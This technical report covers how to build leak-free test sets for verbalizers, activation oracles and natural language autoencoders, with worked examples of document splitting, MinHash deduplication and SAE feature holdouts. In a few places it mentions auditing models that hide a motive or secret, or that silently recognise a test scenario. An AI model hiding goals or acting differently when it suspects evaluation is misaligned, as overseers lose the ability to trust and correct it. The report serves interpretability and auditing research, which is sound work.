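# Building clean held-out evaluation sets for natural-language descriptions of model activations

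## How models are trained to describe activations

To predict the next word, a language model turns text into long lists of numbers called activations. These hold what the model has computed about the text so far, but people can't read them directly. Since about 2024, researchers have trained other language models to take activations as input and describe their contents in ordinary English. Much of the interest comes from safety work. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes how the company used such descriptions while testing Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before release, looking for signs that the models represented a scenario as a test without mentioning it. Checking the descriptions is harder than producing them, because there is no correct description to compare them with, and the systems that write them are trained on large amounts of text, labels and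 questions, any of which can reappear in the test.

### Activations, layers and depth

A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It gives each token a vector (an ordered list of numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, or blocks. At each token position, a layer computes an update from the vectors at that position and earlier ones, then adds it to the position's current vector. The running total is the residual stream. In a toy model with three numbers per token, if the residual stream at the word "it" is (0.2, −1.0, 0.5) and the next layer computes the update (0.1, 0.4, 0.0), the stream becomes (0.3, −0.6, 0.5). That vector, at one layer and one token position, is an activation, and the model that produced it is the target model.

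Real activations are much longer. In Qwen3-8B, an open model used in much of this work, each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers. The model has 36 layers, so a ten-token line of verse yields 360 activations. A layer's depth is its number divided by the total number of layers, so layer 18 of 36 is at 50% depth. This makes layers roughly comparable across models of different sizes.

Layer numbers don't match positions in the list that the usual software returns, because entry 0 holds the vectors from before the first layer. *Qwen3-1.7B Natural Language Autoencoder*, a rebuild of one such system by an individual, AlexWortega, uses layer 18 and so reads entry 19. Anyone who misses the offset will test on a neighbouring layer and get no error message.

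### Why a fluent description can be wrong

A verbalizer is a model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it or answers a question about it. Because a verbalizer is a large language model, it writes fluently whether or not the activation contains the relevant information. In an example from Anthropic, a verbalizer's description of a couplet about a man and a carrot makes plausible remarks on rhyme and humour, but also quotes the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the text. A confabulation is a claim, like this one, that the source text contradicts or does not support. Such claims are easy to catch when the source text is available.

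Other errors can't be detected by comparing the verbalizer's answer with the transcript. In its account of question-answering verbalizers, Anthropic describes a target model that encodes several facts about a user but never combines them to conclude that the user is Irish. A verbalizer with enough capacity could combine them itself. Its answer would then be correct about the user, but the target model would never have drawn that conclusion. Text inversion is a related problem. The verbalizer recovers the input text from the activation and reasons from that text, without reporting anything else the target model computed, so an auditor who already has the transcript learns little.

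*Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that the answer also comes as plain text with no sign of certainty, so its wording doesn't help a reader judge whether it is correct. A few impressive examples therefore prove little. A tester needs many items that are new to the system and whose correct answers are known beforehand. Which items are new depends on how the system's developers trained it.

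### Activation oracles

An activation oracle is a verbalizer trained on labelled examples to answer natural-language questions about activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) described the standard training method in *Activation Oracles*, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) still used an oracle trained that way almost a year later.

The oracle starts as a copy of the target model. For each training example the target model processes some text, and the software collects one or more activations from it. The oracle's prompt names the layer they came from, reserves one placeholder token per activation, and ends with a question, such as whether the sentiment is positive. After the oracle's second layer the software adds each activation to the oracle's own vector at the matching placeholder, rescaled to the same length:

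$$h' = h + \lVert h\rVert\,\frac{v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the oracle's vector at the placeholder, and $v$ is the activation from the target model. Training adjusts a small set of added weights until the oracle's answers match the labels.

The training data contains about one million examples. The smallest share, 64,000, comes from a dataset that Pan and colleagues published in 2024. In its synthetic conversations, a system prompt, which is an instruction placed before the conversation, gives the assistant a trait such as talking like a pirate. The dataset's questions are about the assistant's behaviour, and a model with access to the system prompt wrote the answers.

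Seven existing classification datasets supply another 336,000 examples, 48,000 each. They cover true and false statements, factual relations, sentiment, gender, entailment between sentences, named entities and verb tense. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote around 20 wordings of the question for each task. In two-thirds of these examples, the oracle gets a single activation from near the end of the text. Karvonen and colleagues weighted the mix this way because an oracle given activations for the whole sequence can answer many of the questions by text inversion, a problem that test data must also address.

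The remaining 600,000 examples need no labels because the neighbouring text serves as the answer. The oracle receives one activation or a run of them and has to produce the tokens that came just before or just after. Half the activations come from web pages and half from chat logs. The paper's main text gives lengths of 1 to 20 tokens for both the run and the target, but its appendix gives 1 to 50. If the appendix is right, a single example can span 100 tokens, and anyone trying to keep a test passage out of training would want to allow for that.

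Each of the three datasets draws its activations equally from 25%, 50% and 75% depth, so one oracle works on several layers, although the main evaluations use only 50% depth. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 instead uses activations from one middle layer and trains only on predicting preceding tokens. Karvonen and colleagues also tried adding the short text labels that usually accompany SAE features (directions in activation space found by a sparse autoencoder), but left them out after mixed results. All training activations come from the original target model, never from a fine-tuned variant.

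### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained without questions. Its verbalizer describes an activation in text, and a second model, the reconstructor, predicts the activation from that description. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains the two together so that the reconstructor can recover the activation from the text. Both begin as copies of the target model, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one under study. An NLA in this basic form covers a single layer. For example, kitft's collection *NLA Models* has one for layer 53 of Llama-3.3-70B and one for layer 41 of Gemma-3-27B.

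An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense when it receives an activation in place of a word, so those copies first need a warm start, a supervised stage on descriptions written by another language model, the teacher. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cut documents at random points, collect the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. One snippet, on a purge at the Korean court in 1519, breaks off inside the title "Annals of the Joseon". The teacher wrote that the name of the dynasty had to be completed.

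The teacher is given only the text, not the activation, so its descriptions are guesses about what a model processing that text would represent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this "inevitably introduces unknown biases", which they did not study carefully. If a description in a test matches what a capable reader would infer from the passage, the verbalizer may have learned to imitate such a reader.

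In the warm start, the verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. Training data varies by implementation. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, took five positions from each of 100,000 web documents and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the teacher. *NLA warmstart data (Qwen3-8B, layer 24)*, a dataset from an individual developer, has 131,312 rows for one family's verbalizer and 66,047 for its reconstructor, and records a document identifier, the source text and the layer for each row. The identifier is especially useful to later testers because the same document can appear in two stages even when their data is in separate files.

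Then comes joint reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out outputs and training strengthens those that earn a higher reward. Each step runs as follows:

1. The software draws a batch of activations from a corpus.
2. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of each one.
3. The reconstructor predicts an activation from each description.
4. The verbalizer's reward is higher the closer the prediction lies to the original, and the reconstructor takes an ordinary supervised step towards the original.

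A penalty on drifting too far from the starting point helps keep the descriptions readable. This stage needs no teacher or labels, but it uses a great many documents. Bazzani and Mossing used 128,000 activations (500 iterations of 256), with eight descriptions of each. The corpus for the Claude NLAs was about 95% pretraining-style text, and the rest was transcripts from the later training of earlier Claude models. For the open models that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released, half of the data in this stage was chat data.

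Some systems are trained further. Bazzani and Mossing trained for 50 more iterations with an extra reward from a judge, a language model that grades descriptions against a rubric or a reference. The judge was given the document and four sampled continuations, and it rewarded claims they supported. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues fine-tuned NLA verbalizers on Pan and colleagues' system-prompt questions to turn the verbalizers into activation oracles. An NLA fine-tuned this way has been trained on the data from both recipes.

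### Measuring reconstruction

The quantity that joint training pushes down is the average squared distance between an activation $h$ and its reconstruction $\hat h$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2$$

On its own this number means little, since it depends on how spread out the activations are. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore report the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with that of a lazy reconstructor that always predicts the mean activation $\bar h$:

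$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

An FVE of 0 means the reconstructor does no better than predicting the mean, and an FVE of 1 means perfect recovery. For example, the activations (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a mean of (0.5, 0.5), and each lies at a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor predicts (0.8, 0.2) for the first and (0.4, 0.8) for the second, the squared errors are 0.08 and 0.20, which average 0.14. The FVE is then 1 − 0.14/0.5 = 0.72. If the average error stayed the same but the activations had an average squared distance of only 0.25 from their mean, the FVE would drop to 0.44. A holdout of very similar documents can therefore lower the FVE even if the system is no worse.

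In the NLAs of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the warm start typically brings FVE to 0.3–0.4, and joint training raises it to 0.6–0.8. Such figures may come from training data rather than held-out data. For example, kitft's model card for a released verbalizer, *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*, gives 0.752 and states that this is on the training set. AlexWortega quotes about 0.375 for what appears to be the same release, using a variant of the score with a different name, so reports of FVE also need to state how it was calculated.

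The second caution is that the formula does not measure meaning. In early runs without a warm start, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw some verbalizers degenerate into garbled text while FVE kept rising. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites a similar remark by Chalnev, who independently built a closely related system. He took his good retrieval results as confirming mostly "that the cycle is working, not that the descriptions are good".

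### Training, validation and test data

Machine learning developers conventionally use training data to set a model's weights, validation data to choose between versions (for example, between two learning rates), and test data to measure the finished system. Test data should not influence any earlier step. Leakage is any way that information about test items reaches the system before the test.

In this report, a training stage is any step that fits or selects the system, including the choice of prompt, checkpoint or layer. Selection counts because it is a form of fitting and can inflate a score by chance. Suppose twenty checkpoints (saved copies of a model at different points in training) all have a true accuracy of 50%, and each is tested on 200 questions of the same kind. If their errors are independent, the best score will be between 56% and 57% on average. If a developer publishes that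 checkpoint with that score, the 6 to 7 points above 50% are due to chance.

Karvonen and colleagues kept only some of their tuning separate from their reported evaluations. For each secret-keeping task, they wrote two oracle prompts by hand and picked one using a separate set of validation prompts. But they chose the learning rate and the oracle layer where activations are injected partly on benchmarks they also reported. This probably did little harm for the learning rate, because the full-mixture oracle's performance barely changed over most of the range. The injection layer mattered more on Llama-3.3-70B, where the rejected option scored 1 to 11% lower. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they were stricter and chose the learning rate using validation data and evaluations other than those they reported.

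The choice of layer can also carry information about the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested an NLA on a model organism, which is a model fine-tuned to have a particular secret or behaviour so that the right answer is known. They read activations just before the midpoint, where earlier research had located a feature tied to this model's hidden motive. An NLA from two-thirds of the way up did not reveal the motive, although it often mentioned specific biases that followed from it. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have earlier research to guide the choice of layer. The NLA also started from the model organism's own weights, as it would in a real audit, so the secret was present from the start even though the NLA's training corpus contained no document about it.

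Researchers disagree about what makes a test clean. One view is that it's enough for the test documents not to have been used in any training stage, while a stricter view is that whole tasks must be new to the system. A third is that the answers must be absent from the text the target model processed, and a fourth is that there must be proof that the description draws on the activation at all. All four standards require a record of the data used in each training stage.

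| Stage | What can enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | Pretraining text of the target model; a planted secret | NLA that starts from a model organism (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
| Oracle, system-prompt questions | Conversations, questions, model-written answers | 64,000 examples (Karvonen and colleagues) |
| Oracle, classification | Texts, dataset labels, question wordings | 336,000 examples from seven datasets |
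| Oracle, context prediction | Web and chat documents, with neighbouring text as the answer | 600,000 examples |
| NLA, teacher summaries | Documents; the teacher's guesses | Summaries by Claude Opus 4.5 |
| NLA, verbalizer warm start | Activations paired with summaries | 131,312 rows (*NLA warmstart data*) |
| NLA, reconstructor warm start | Summaries paired with activations | 66,047 rows in the same dataset |
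| NLA, joint reinforcement learning | Documents, by way of their activations | 128,000 activations (Bazzani and Mossing) |
| Later supervision | Documents, continuations and a judge's grades, or question–answer pairs | 50 further iterations with a judge |
| Choice of settings | Scores on whatever data guided the choice | Learning rate and injection layer of the oracle |
| Choice of prompt | Questions and answers from a validation set | Better of two handwritten oracle prompts |
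| Choice of checkpoint | Scores of rival versions | Version marked "best" on a 200-sample evaluation (AlexWortega) |
| Choice of layer and token position | Scores by layer; prior knowledge of where the answer lies | Layer just before the midpoint for the model organism |
| Tuning of the judge | Hand-graded outputs, rubric wording | Rubric adjusted on 22 audit reports, then frozen (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |

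## Holding out documents and features

The weakest standard for a clean test is that no training stage used its documents. For a system that explains SAE features instead of activations from text, the equivalent is that no training stage used the test features.

There is a good case for holding out only documents. Scoring an NLA's reconstructions requires no labels, because the original activation is the right answer. Any new web page can therefore become a test item, and the only work is running the models on it. The standard error of an accuracy is at most 0.5 percentage points with 10,000 documents, but can reach 3.5 points with 200. If the documents are a random sample, the result is an unbiased estimate of performance on new documents from the same source. Anyone who has the list of documents can run the same test on another system. Tests built around model organisms are much smaller,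 since someone has to train each organism.

Stricter tests also need held-out documents. If a tester devises a task that the verbalizer was not trained on but applies it to documents from the training data, the verbalizer may identify a document and answer using memorised information.

### Why the split must be by document

Developers usually take several activations from each document. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) took ten from each page of FineWeb, a large public collection of web text. *Exploring generalization in NLAs*, a replication posted on the forum LessWrong, also took ten from each of 100,000 FineWeb pages, a million in total.

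Suppose a developer shuffles that million and sends each activation to training with probability 0.9 and to the test with probability 0.1. A test activation has nine siblings from the same document, and it has none in training only if all nine also went to the test:

$$P(\text{no sibling in training}) = 0.1^9 = 10^{-9}$$

Among roughly 100,000 test activations, the expected number without a sibling (another activation from the same document) in training is 0.0001. On average, a test activation has 8.1 siblings in training. Taking fewer positions per document hardly helps. At five per document, the number Bazzani and Mossing used for their warm start, the probability that a test activation has no sibling in training is one in 10,000, so about five of 50,000 test activations would be clean.

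Descriptions of sibling tokens from the same passage would mention mostly the same things. For example, a verbalizer trained on the 300th token of the passage on the Korean purge of 1519 has already learned from a summary that names the dynasty and the style of the chronicle. Nearly all of that summary is still true at the 340th token, so the verbalizer can score well there by recognising the passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that true claims about a text recur across descriptions of neighbouring tokens more often than false ones. This recurrence helps a reader decide which claims to trust, but it also means that one token's description contains much of the correct description for the next.

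A developer can estimate how much a random split of activations would raise a particular system's score. Along with the test documents, they set aside a few positions from the training documents. After training, they score both groups. If the held-out positions from the training documents score higher than those from the test documents, the difference is the estimate.

### Assigning documents before extracting activations

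The safest procedure runs in this order:

1. Pool every document that any training stage or test might use, and remove near-duplicates.
2. Assign each remaining document to one training stage, to validation or to the test, using a hash of its identifier.
3. Save the list of assignments, with a checksum of each text.
4. Run the target model and extract activations.

A hash function turns a string into a number that looks random but is always the same for that string. The developer could hash each document's identifier, such as "page-81734", divide the result by 100 and use the remainder to assign the document. Documents with remainders of 0–19 could go to the verbalizer's warm start, 20–39 to the reconstructor's warm start, 40–79 to joint reinforcement learning, 80–84 to validation and 85–99 to the test.

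This rule does not depend on the order of the files, and a document stays in the same split when the corpus grows. A shuffle with a fixed random seed does depend on file order, and adding one page can reassign all the others. If several developers applied the same rule to the same corpus, they would hold out the same pages, so one test set would be clean for all their systems.

The hash must use an identifier for the whole document. Hashing the row numbers of a table of activations would scatter activations from the same document across splits, just as a shuffle does. A page that a crawler collected twice may have two identifiers, and the hash would then treat it as two documents, so duplicates have to be removed before documents are assigned to splits.

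Extraction comes last because once activations are in a table, each row looks like an independent example. Standard tools split rows at random, which can put activations from the same document in both the training and test sets. Extracting last also keeps test data out of statistics that would otherwise be calculated over the whole collection. For instance, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest scaling each activation, before the verbalizer receives it, to about the 75th percentile of activation lengths in a large corpus. This number reveals almost nothing about any one page, but it is just as easy to calculate from training documents alone.

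The saved list makes the test repeatable. It should record the identifiers, corpus version and token positions, and the same assignment should apply at every layer.

### Keeping the training stages apart

The same hash can assign different documents to each training stage. Lek and colleagues kept FineWeb pages of at least 128 tokens, truncated them to 1,024, and divided them into three non-overlapping groups: 25% for the verbalizer's warm start, 25% for the reconstructor's, and 50% for joint training.

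They don't explain why the two warm starts use different pages, but separate pages plausibly prevent a shortcut in joint training. If both models had trained on the same summaries, the reconstructor might already link a particular summary to a particular activation, and the verbalizer could earn reward by reciting that summary. With different pages, the reconstructor starts joint training without having seen the verbalizer's examples.

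The three shares add up to 100%, so the split leaves nothing for testing. In an appendix, Lek and colleagues mention monitoring the reconstructor on a fixed panel of held-out activations and explanations, but they don't say which pages the panel came from. They report an FVE of about 0.75 for their reruns of the standard method, which is a training figure, like the one on kitft's model card.

The FVE logged during training can be close to a held-out FVE or well above it, depending on details that model cards rarely give. If joint training makes a single pass through its data, the software scores each batch before the system has trained on those activations. With ten positions per document, however, earlier batches may have included other activations from the same document. To prevent this, the developer would need to put all of a document's activations in the same batch or take only one from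 each document.

For everything except reconstruction, Lek and colleagues used other test items:

| Test | Items | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the text, such as topic, tense or a named person | 1,344 texts, 112 for each of 12 tasks | To be named when the code is released |
| Picking the true 32-token continuation from ten | 500 documents | Not named |
| Predicting whether the target model answers, refuses or asks for clarification | 248 conversations | LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of chat logs |

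Only the conversations clearly come from outside the training corpus. The 500 documents could be FineWeb pages. Classification datasets often consist of news stories, reviews or encyclopedia entries, copies of which can appear in any large web crawl. The examples may well be held out, as Lek and colleagues say, but nobody else can check until the sources are public.

Lek and colleagues also used these three tests to choose a checkpoint for each run. They evaluated checkpoints 100 updates apart and reported the one with the best average on the tests among updates 1,300 to 1,600. Choosing the best of four checkpoints on more than 2,000 items probably inflates the score by no more than a percentage point, but it slightly favours their runs over Anthropic's released NLAs, which they tested as published.

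An outsider can't easily repeat Anthropic's tests either. The training code is public, but Lek and colleagues note that the evaluation code is not, so they wrote their own versions of the tasks and got similar scores. Training data also complicates comparisons between systems. kitft's card lists two sources, WildChat-1M (another collection of chat logs) and Ultra-FineWeb (a filtered version of FineWeb). A FineWeb page held out from Lek and colleagues' runs may therefore have been in the released model's training data. Filtered corpora may also drop or change the original identifiers, in which case the only way to find the overlap is to compare the texts themselves.

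If another system writes the reference descriptions, its training data matters too. *Exploring generalization in NLAs* used a released NLA to write the descriptions for training a new one. If a tester used the released NLA to write reference descriptions, they might be better for pages it was trained on, so the test set would also have to exclude those pages.

### Finding near-duplicates

Many press releases, licence texts and news stories appear on multiple websites with small changes. Comparing every pair of documents directly to find these near-duplicates is too slow, since 100,000 documents make about five billion pairs. MinHash is a standard shortcut for finding them.

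The first step turns each document into a set of short overlapping word sequences, called shingles. With three-word shingles, "the cat sat on the mat" becomes *the cat sat*, *cat sat on*, *sat on the* and *on the mat*. Replacing "mat" with "rug" changes only the last shingle, so the two sentences share three of their five distinct shingles. That ratio, 3/5 = 0.6, is their Jaccard similarity, $s$.

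Next, the software hashes every shingle and keeps only the smallest value for each document. Each of the five distinct shingles is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The two documents' minimums match exactly when the shingle with the smallest hash is one they share, which happens with probability 3/5, so the chance of a match equals the similarity. Repeating this with 100 different hash functions gives each document a signature of 100 numbers, however long the text is.

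To avoid comparing all the signatures, the software cuts each into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers and flags two documents if at least one whole band matches. A given band matches with probability $s^r$, so all $b$ bands fail with probability $(1 - s^r)^b$. The chance of flagging a pair is

$$P = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

With 20 bands of five, a pair at similarity 0.8 has $s^r = 0.328$, and $P = 1 - 0.672^{20}$, or 99.96%. At 0.4 the chance is 19%. The same 100 numbers cut into ten bands of ten give a much stricter filter:

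| Similarity | Flagged, 20 bands of 5 | Flagged, 10 bands of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6% | under 0.01% |
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 99% |

The looser setting is better for a test set because a missed pair may put a training page in the test. A false alarm only requires one exact comparison or, at worst, discarding one page from a huge supply.

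MinHash measures shared wording, so it misses a paraphrase, a translation, or a second newspaper's report of the same event. Comparing document embeddings (vectors that represent the meaning of a text) can find some of these. The developer then has to decide how similar in subject two texts must be to count as copies.

It also misses short passages inside long ones. For example, a 128-word test text has 124 five-word shingles, and a 1,024-word training page has 1,020. If the page contains the whole test text, their similarity is about 0.12, and 20 bands of five would flag the pair about once in 2,000 times. A better check for this case is the share of the test text's shingles that occur anywhere in the training data, which would be 100%.

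Later text can't affect earlier activations, so two web pages that open with the same 60-word cookie notice have identical activations within it, even if the articles below have nothing in common. Chat data has the same problem when many conversations begin with the same system prompt. A similarity score for whole documents won't reveal these duplicates. After extraction, a tester can hash the text up to each test position, look for that hash among the training positions, and drop any matches.

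Sometimes a test needs texts that are almost the same. Lek and colleagues pair each of 1,316 test texts with a similarly worded text that has a different answer, much as "Alice lent Bob a book" differs from "Bob lent Alice a book". A filter that removed near-duplicates within the test would delete one text from each pair. The solution is to group similar texts and keep each group on the same side of the train-test split.

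If the system is already finished, the tester can only remove items from the test. This shifts the sample slightly towards unusual text, because widely copied pages are the most likely to be removed. Removing items also can't undo the target model's own pretraining, which may have included the same pages.

### Holding out SAE features

When a verbalizer explains SAE features, its input is a feature's direction and the correct answer is the feature's existing label, so the evaluation set is built by holding out features.

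Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, trained several models to explain features of Llama-3.1-8B. They held out 50 features at each of 31 layers, 1,550 in all, and trained on up to about 128,000 per layer. They scored the descriptions in two ways. A judge compared each description with the feature's existing label, and a language model called a simulator used the description to predict how strongly the feature would respond to each token of a text. The simulator score was the correlation between the predicted and true responses, multiplied by 100.

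They also tested two kinds of vector that were absent from training: full activations from FineWeb text, and differences between the activations of two sentences that vary in one fact, such as "Paris is the capital of" and "Rome is the capital of". These vectors have no existing labels, so only the simulator can score them.

| Method | Held-out features, judge | Held-out features, simulator | Full activations, simulator | Differences, simulator |
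|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 76.2 | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 70.3 | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, random projection | 63.9 | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, trained, aligned projection | 74.1 | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Copying the nearest training feature's label | 58.5 | 33.7 | 38.9 | 18.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained | 40.1 | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

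The projection in the table is a linear map that converts the target model's vectors to the size the larger model uses.

The row for copying shows the weakness of this split. For each test feature, this baseline finds the training feature with the most similar direction and repeats its label. It does this without interpreting the test feature, yet it scores 58.5 with the judge, more than three-quarters of the trained model's 76.2. Many held-out features must therefore closely resemble training features. The trained model beats copying, which is evidence of generalization, but the 17.7-point margin is a fairer measure of that generalization than the full score.

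Some of these related features are probably in other layers. Because each layer only adds to the residual stream, a direction found at layer 14 may also appear at layer 15. Li and colleagues found that copying worked better on Llama-3.1-8B when the search covered all layers than when it covered only the test feature's layer, though the two searches scored about the same on Gemma-2-9B. The layer number also had little effect on the trained explainer's descriptions. When Li and colleagues removed it from the prompt, 77% of the tokens stayed the same, and when they gave a wrong number, 75% did. They suggest that SAEs at different layers map onto roughly similar spaces. If so, holding out a feature at one layer while training on a near-copy at the next is much like putting examples from one document in both the training and test sets.

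The remedy is also similar. Before the split, the developer calculates the cosine similarity between feature directions, groups those that are close, and assigns each group to one side. Two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.016, so a similarity of 0.5 is very unlikely to arise by chance. Labels need the same check, because an explainer trained on "references to legal proceedings" hundreds of times may output it for any feature related to law. Any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but a developer can avoid depending on it by reporting scores separately for test features whose nearest training features are close, moderately distant or far away.

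Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SAEVerbalizer*, avoided part of this problem by training each verbalizer on one SAE at one layer. They drew 12,000 to 48,000 training examples and three separate test sets from that SAE's dictionary (its full set of features), with no feature in both training and test. They also report that a trained verbalizer works on dictionaries from separately trained SAEs. This is useful in practice but is a weaker test of generalization, because two SAEs trained on similar activations are likely to find many of the same directions, so the new dictionary may contain features that closely match the training ones.

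Their results also show that the score depends heavily on which features a tester holds out. Every feature in two of the test sets met the same strict standard for label quality, but one set came from all over the dictionary and the other from its lowest-numbered features, which the SAE's training objective prioritizes. For Gemma-3-27B at layer 16, with 12,000 training examples, the verbalizer's explanation agreed with the existing label for 49.2% of the first set and 80.5% of the second. With 48,000 examples, the first figure rose only to 56.1%. A developer who happened to hold out the first few hundred features in the file would report a far better result than one who sampled at random.

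Filtering by label quality limits the result to features with good labels, which may also be easier to explain. Without filtering, many apparent errors are due to faulty labels. Li and colleagues inspected 100 descriptions that the judge had scored at zero, and attributed about 44% to poor labels and about 27% to the explainer itself. One feature responded to phrases like "rather than". Its label described technical terms about computation, while the explainer had correctly described comparisons and contrasts. A sensible compromise is to sample features at random and report results for both the whole sample and the part with reliable labels.

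### Separate excerpts for explaining and scoring

The labels themselves need held-out data. The usual method, which grew out of work on individual neurons by Bills and colleagues in 2023, gives a language model (the explainer) some of the excerpts on which a feature is most active and asks what they have in common. A simulator then uses the answer to predict the feature's activity on other excerpts. By a long-standing rule, these must not include any that the explainer was given.

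For example, suppose the top five excerpts for a feature are all pie recipes published in March. The label "pie recipes from March" would fit them perfectly. But the feature might activate on any recipe, in which case the label's score would fall on new excerpts. Scoring on the original five would reward the details that make the label too narrow. The scoring set should also include excerpts where the feature is inactive, because otherwise a label as broad as "English text" would not be penalised.

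If a developer writes ten candidate labels and keeps the one that scores best, the final score should come from a third set, separate from the sets used to write the labels and to choose among them. All three sets need to come from different documents, since two paragraphs of one recipe are hardly independent.

The held-out features have to be kept out of the simulator's training data as well as the explainer's. Li and colleagues trained their simulator on existing feature labels and FineWeb excerpts. If those labels included one for any of the 1,550 test features, the simulator might predict that feature's activity from memory and score a vague description too highly.

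### The limits of unseen text from the same corpus

The main objection to this standard is that it tests only a narrow kind of generalization. If a corpus consists of web pages, the held-out documents are web pages with the same mix of subjects and styles. An auditor is more likely to study conversations or long transcripts of a model using tools.

Lek and colleagues' results contain a hint of the difference. They compared Anthropic's released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B with their own rerun, which they trained on web pages alone. The released model was trained on an even mix of chat and web text, according to kitft's model card. The released NLA and the rerun scored about the same on the two tests that use ordinary text, with 79.4% and 79.7% on classification and 98.0% and 97.6% on choosing the continuation. On predicting how the target model would respond in a conversation, the released NLA scored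 82.7 and the rerun 74.9. This is weak evidence, because the test has only 248 conversations, the two systems also had different teachers, and the same comparison for Gemma-3-12B shows a gap of only one point. Still, testing on held-out web pages alone would not have shown any difference on Qwen.

In Li and colleagues' experiment, explainers with similar scores on held-out features differed widely on full activations. On held-out features, Llama-3.1-8B scored 45.1 and Qwen3-8B scored 40.6 under their simulator, so either would look like a reasonable choice of explainer. On full activations, Llama-3.1-8B rose to 49.7 while Qwen3-8B dropped to 21.1, less than half the score of an untrained copy of Llama-3.1-8B. The 70-billion-parameter model with a random projection fell even further, from 39.5 to 12.6. When Li and colleagues first trained the projection to align the two models' activations,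 that model's score on full activations almost tripled, although its score on held-out features rose by less than six points. Testing on 15,000 held-out features instead of 1,550 would have made the held-out scores more precise, but would not have revealed that two of the explainers could barely describe full activations.

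## Holding out whole tasks and datasets

Users of a verbalizer will ask questions that its developers never thought of. An auditor might want to know whether a model suspects a user of lying, or why it is about to abandon a line of reasoning. If a test uses new documents but only the questions from training, its score is a poor predictor of how well the verbalizer will answer such questions. Under a stricter standard, developers hold out whole datasets and whole kinds of question.

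Comparing oracles with linear probes gives another reason to hold out whole tasks. A linear probe is a simple classifier that multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, and answers yes or no depending on whether the total passes a threshold. Training one takes very little compute, but each probe answers only one question. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on narrow sets of tasks and found that they could match linear probes but never significantly beat them. Someone who already has labelled examples for a question may as well train a probe. An oracle is worth the extra compute mainly when no labelled examples exist, so a test should measure how well it answers questions it never trained on.

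### Four distances from the training data

A test can depart from the training data in four ways:

| What is new | Example for an activation oracle |
|---|---|
| Items from a known dataset | It trained on the sentiment of some film reviews and has to judge other reviews from the same collection |
| The dataset, for a known question | It trained to recognise descriptions of men in one dataset and has to say whether historical figures from another are male |
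| The kind of question | It never trained on questions about language and has to say whether a text is in English |
| The source of the activations | It trained on the original target model and receives activations from a fine-tuned copy |

New items from a training dataset show whether the oracle has memorised its training examples, but they share any quirks of that dataset. Changing the dataset exposes some of those quirks. A new kind of question tests whether the oracle generalises to a property it was not trained to report.

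The source of the activations can change even if the text and the question are familiar. Examples include secret-keeping models, which developers fine-tune to hide a piece of information, and differences between activations. Karvonen and colleagues ran a harmless prompt asking for a joke through a model and a copy fine-tuned on a subject such as risky financial advice, then subtracted the original's activations from the copy's. They gave the result to an oracle that had never trained on difference vectors. An auditing agent using the oracle's descriptions averaged 2 out of 5, which on their scale means that it identified the subject of the fine-tuning. A specialised method did equally well. Most of the fine-tuned models showed almost no bad behaviour outside that subject, so a much higher score may not have been possible.

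Oracles that always trained on the same token position generalized poorly, so Karvonen and colleagues took training activations from one to five tokens before the end of a text.

An explainer that does well at one distance may not do well at another. The explainers that coped with held-out SAE features, for example, failed to cope with full activations. Many tests also change several things at once. If an oracle fails on an unfamiliar question about a fine-tuned model, the tester can't tell whether the question or the model caused the failure. Testing a familiar question on the fine-tuned model and the unfamiliar question on the original model would help separate the two causes.

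### How the original LatentQA work split its data

Activation oracles build on *LatentQA* (Pan, Chen and Steinhardt, 2024), which used test data at several of these distances. The oracles' system-prompt questions come from its dataset. A language model wrote the dataset's system prompts, which Pan et al. call control prompts.

For one evaluation, Pan and colleagues made another 500 control prompts with the same pipeline that produced the training prompts, then removed any duplicates of those training prompts. The remaining prompts are new items from a known dataset, so they probably still share subjects, phrasing and other patterns with the training prompts.

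A second evaluation used 50 personas that did not occur in training, 25 easy and 25 hard, although the verbalizer had already been trained to identify the persona a model had adopted. A third evaluation differed most from training because it used relational queries, and the training data contained none. The answer to a relational query is a fact connected to something in the text, such as a country's currency.

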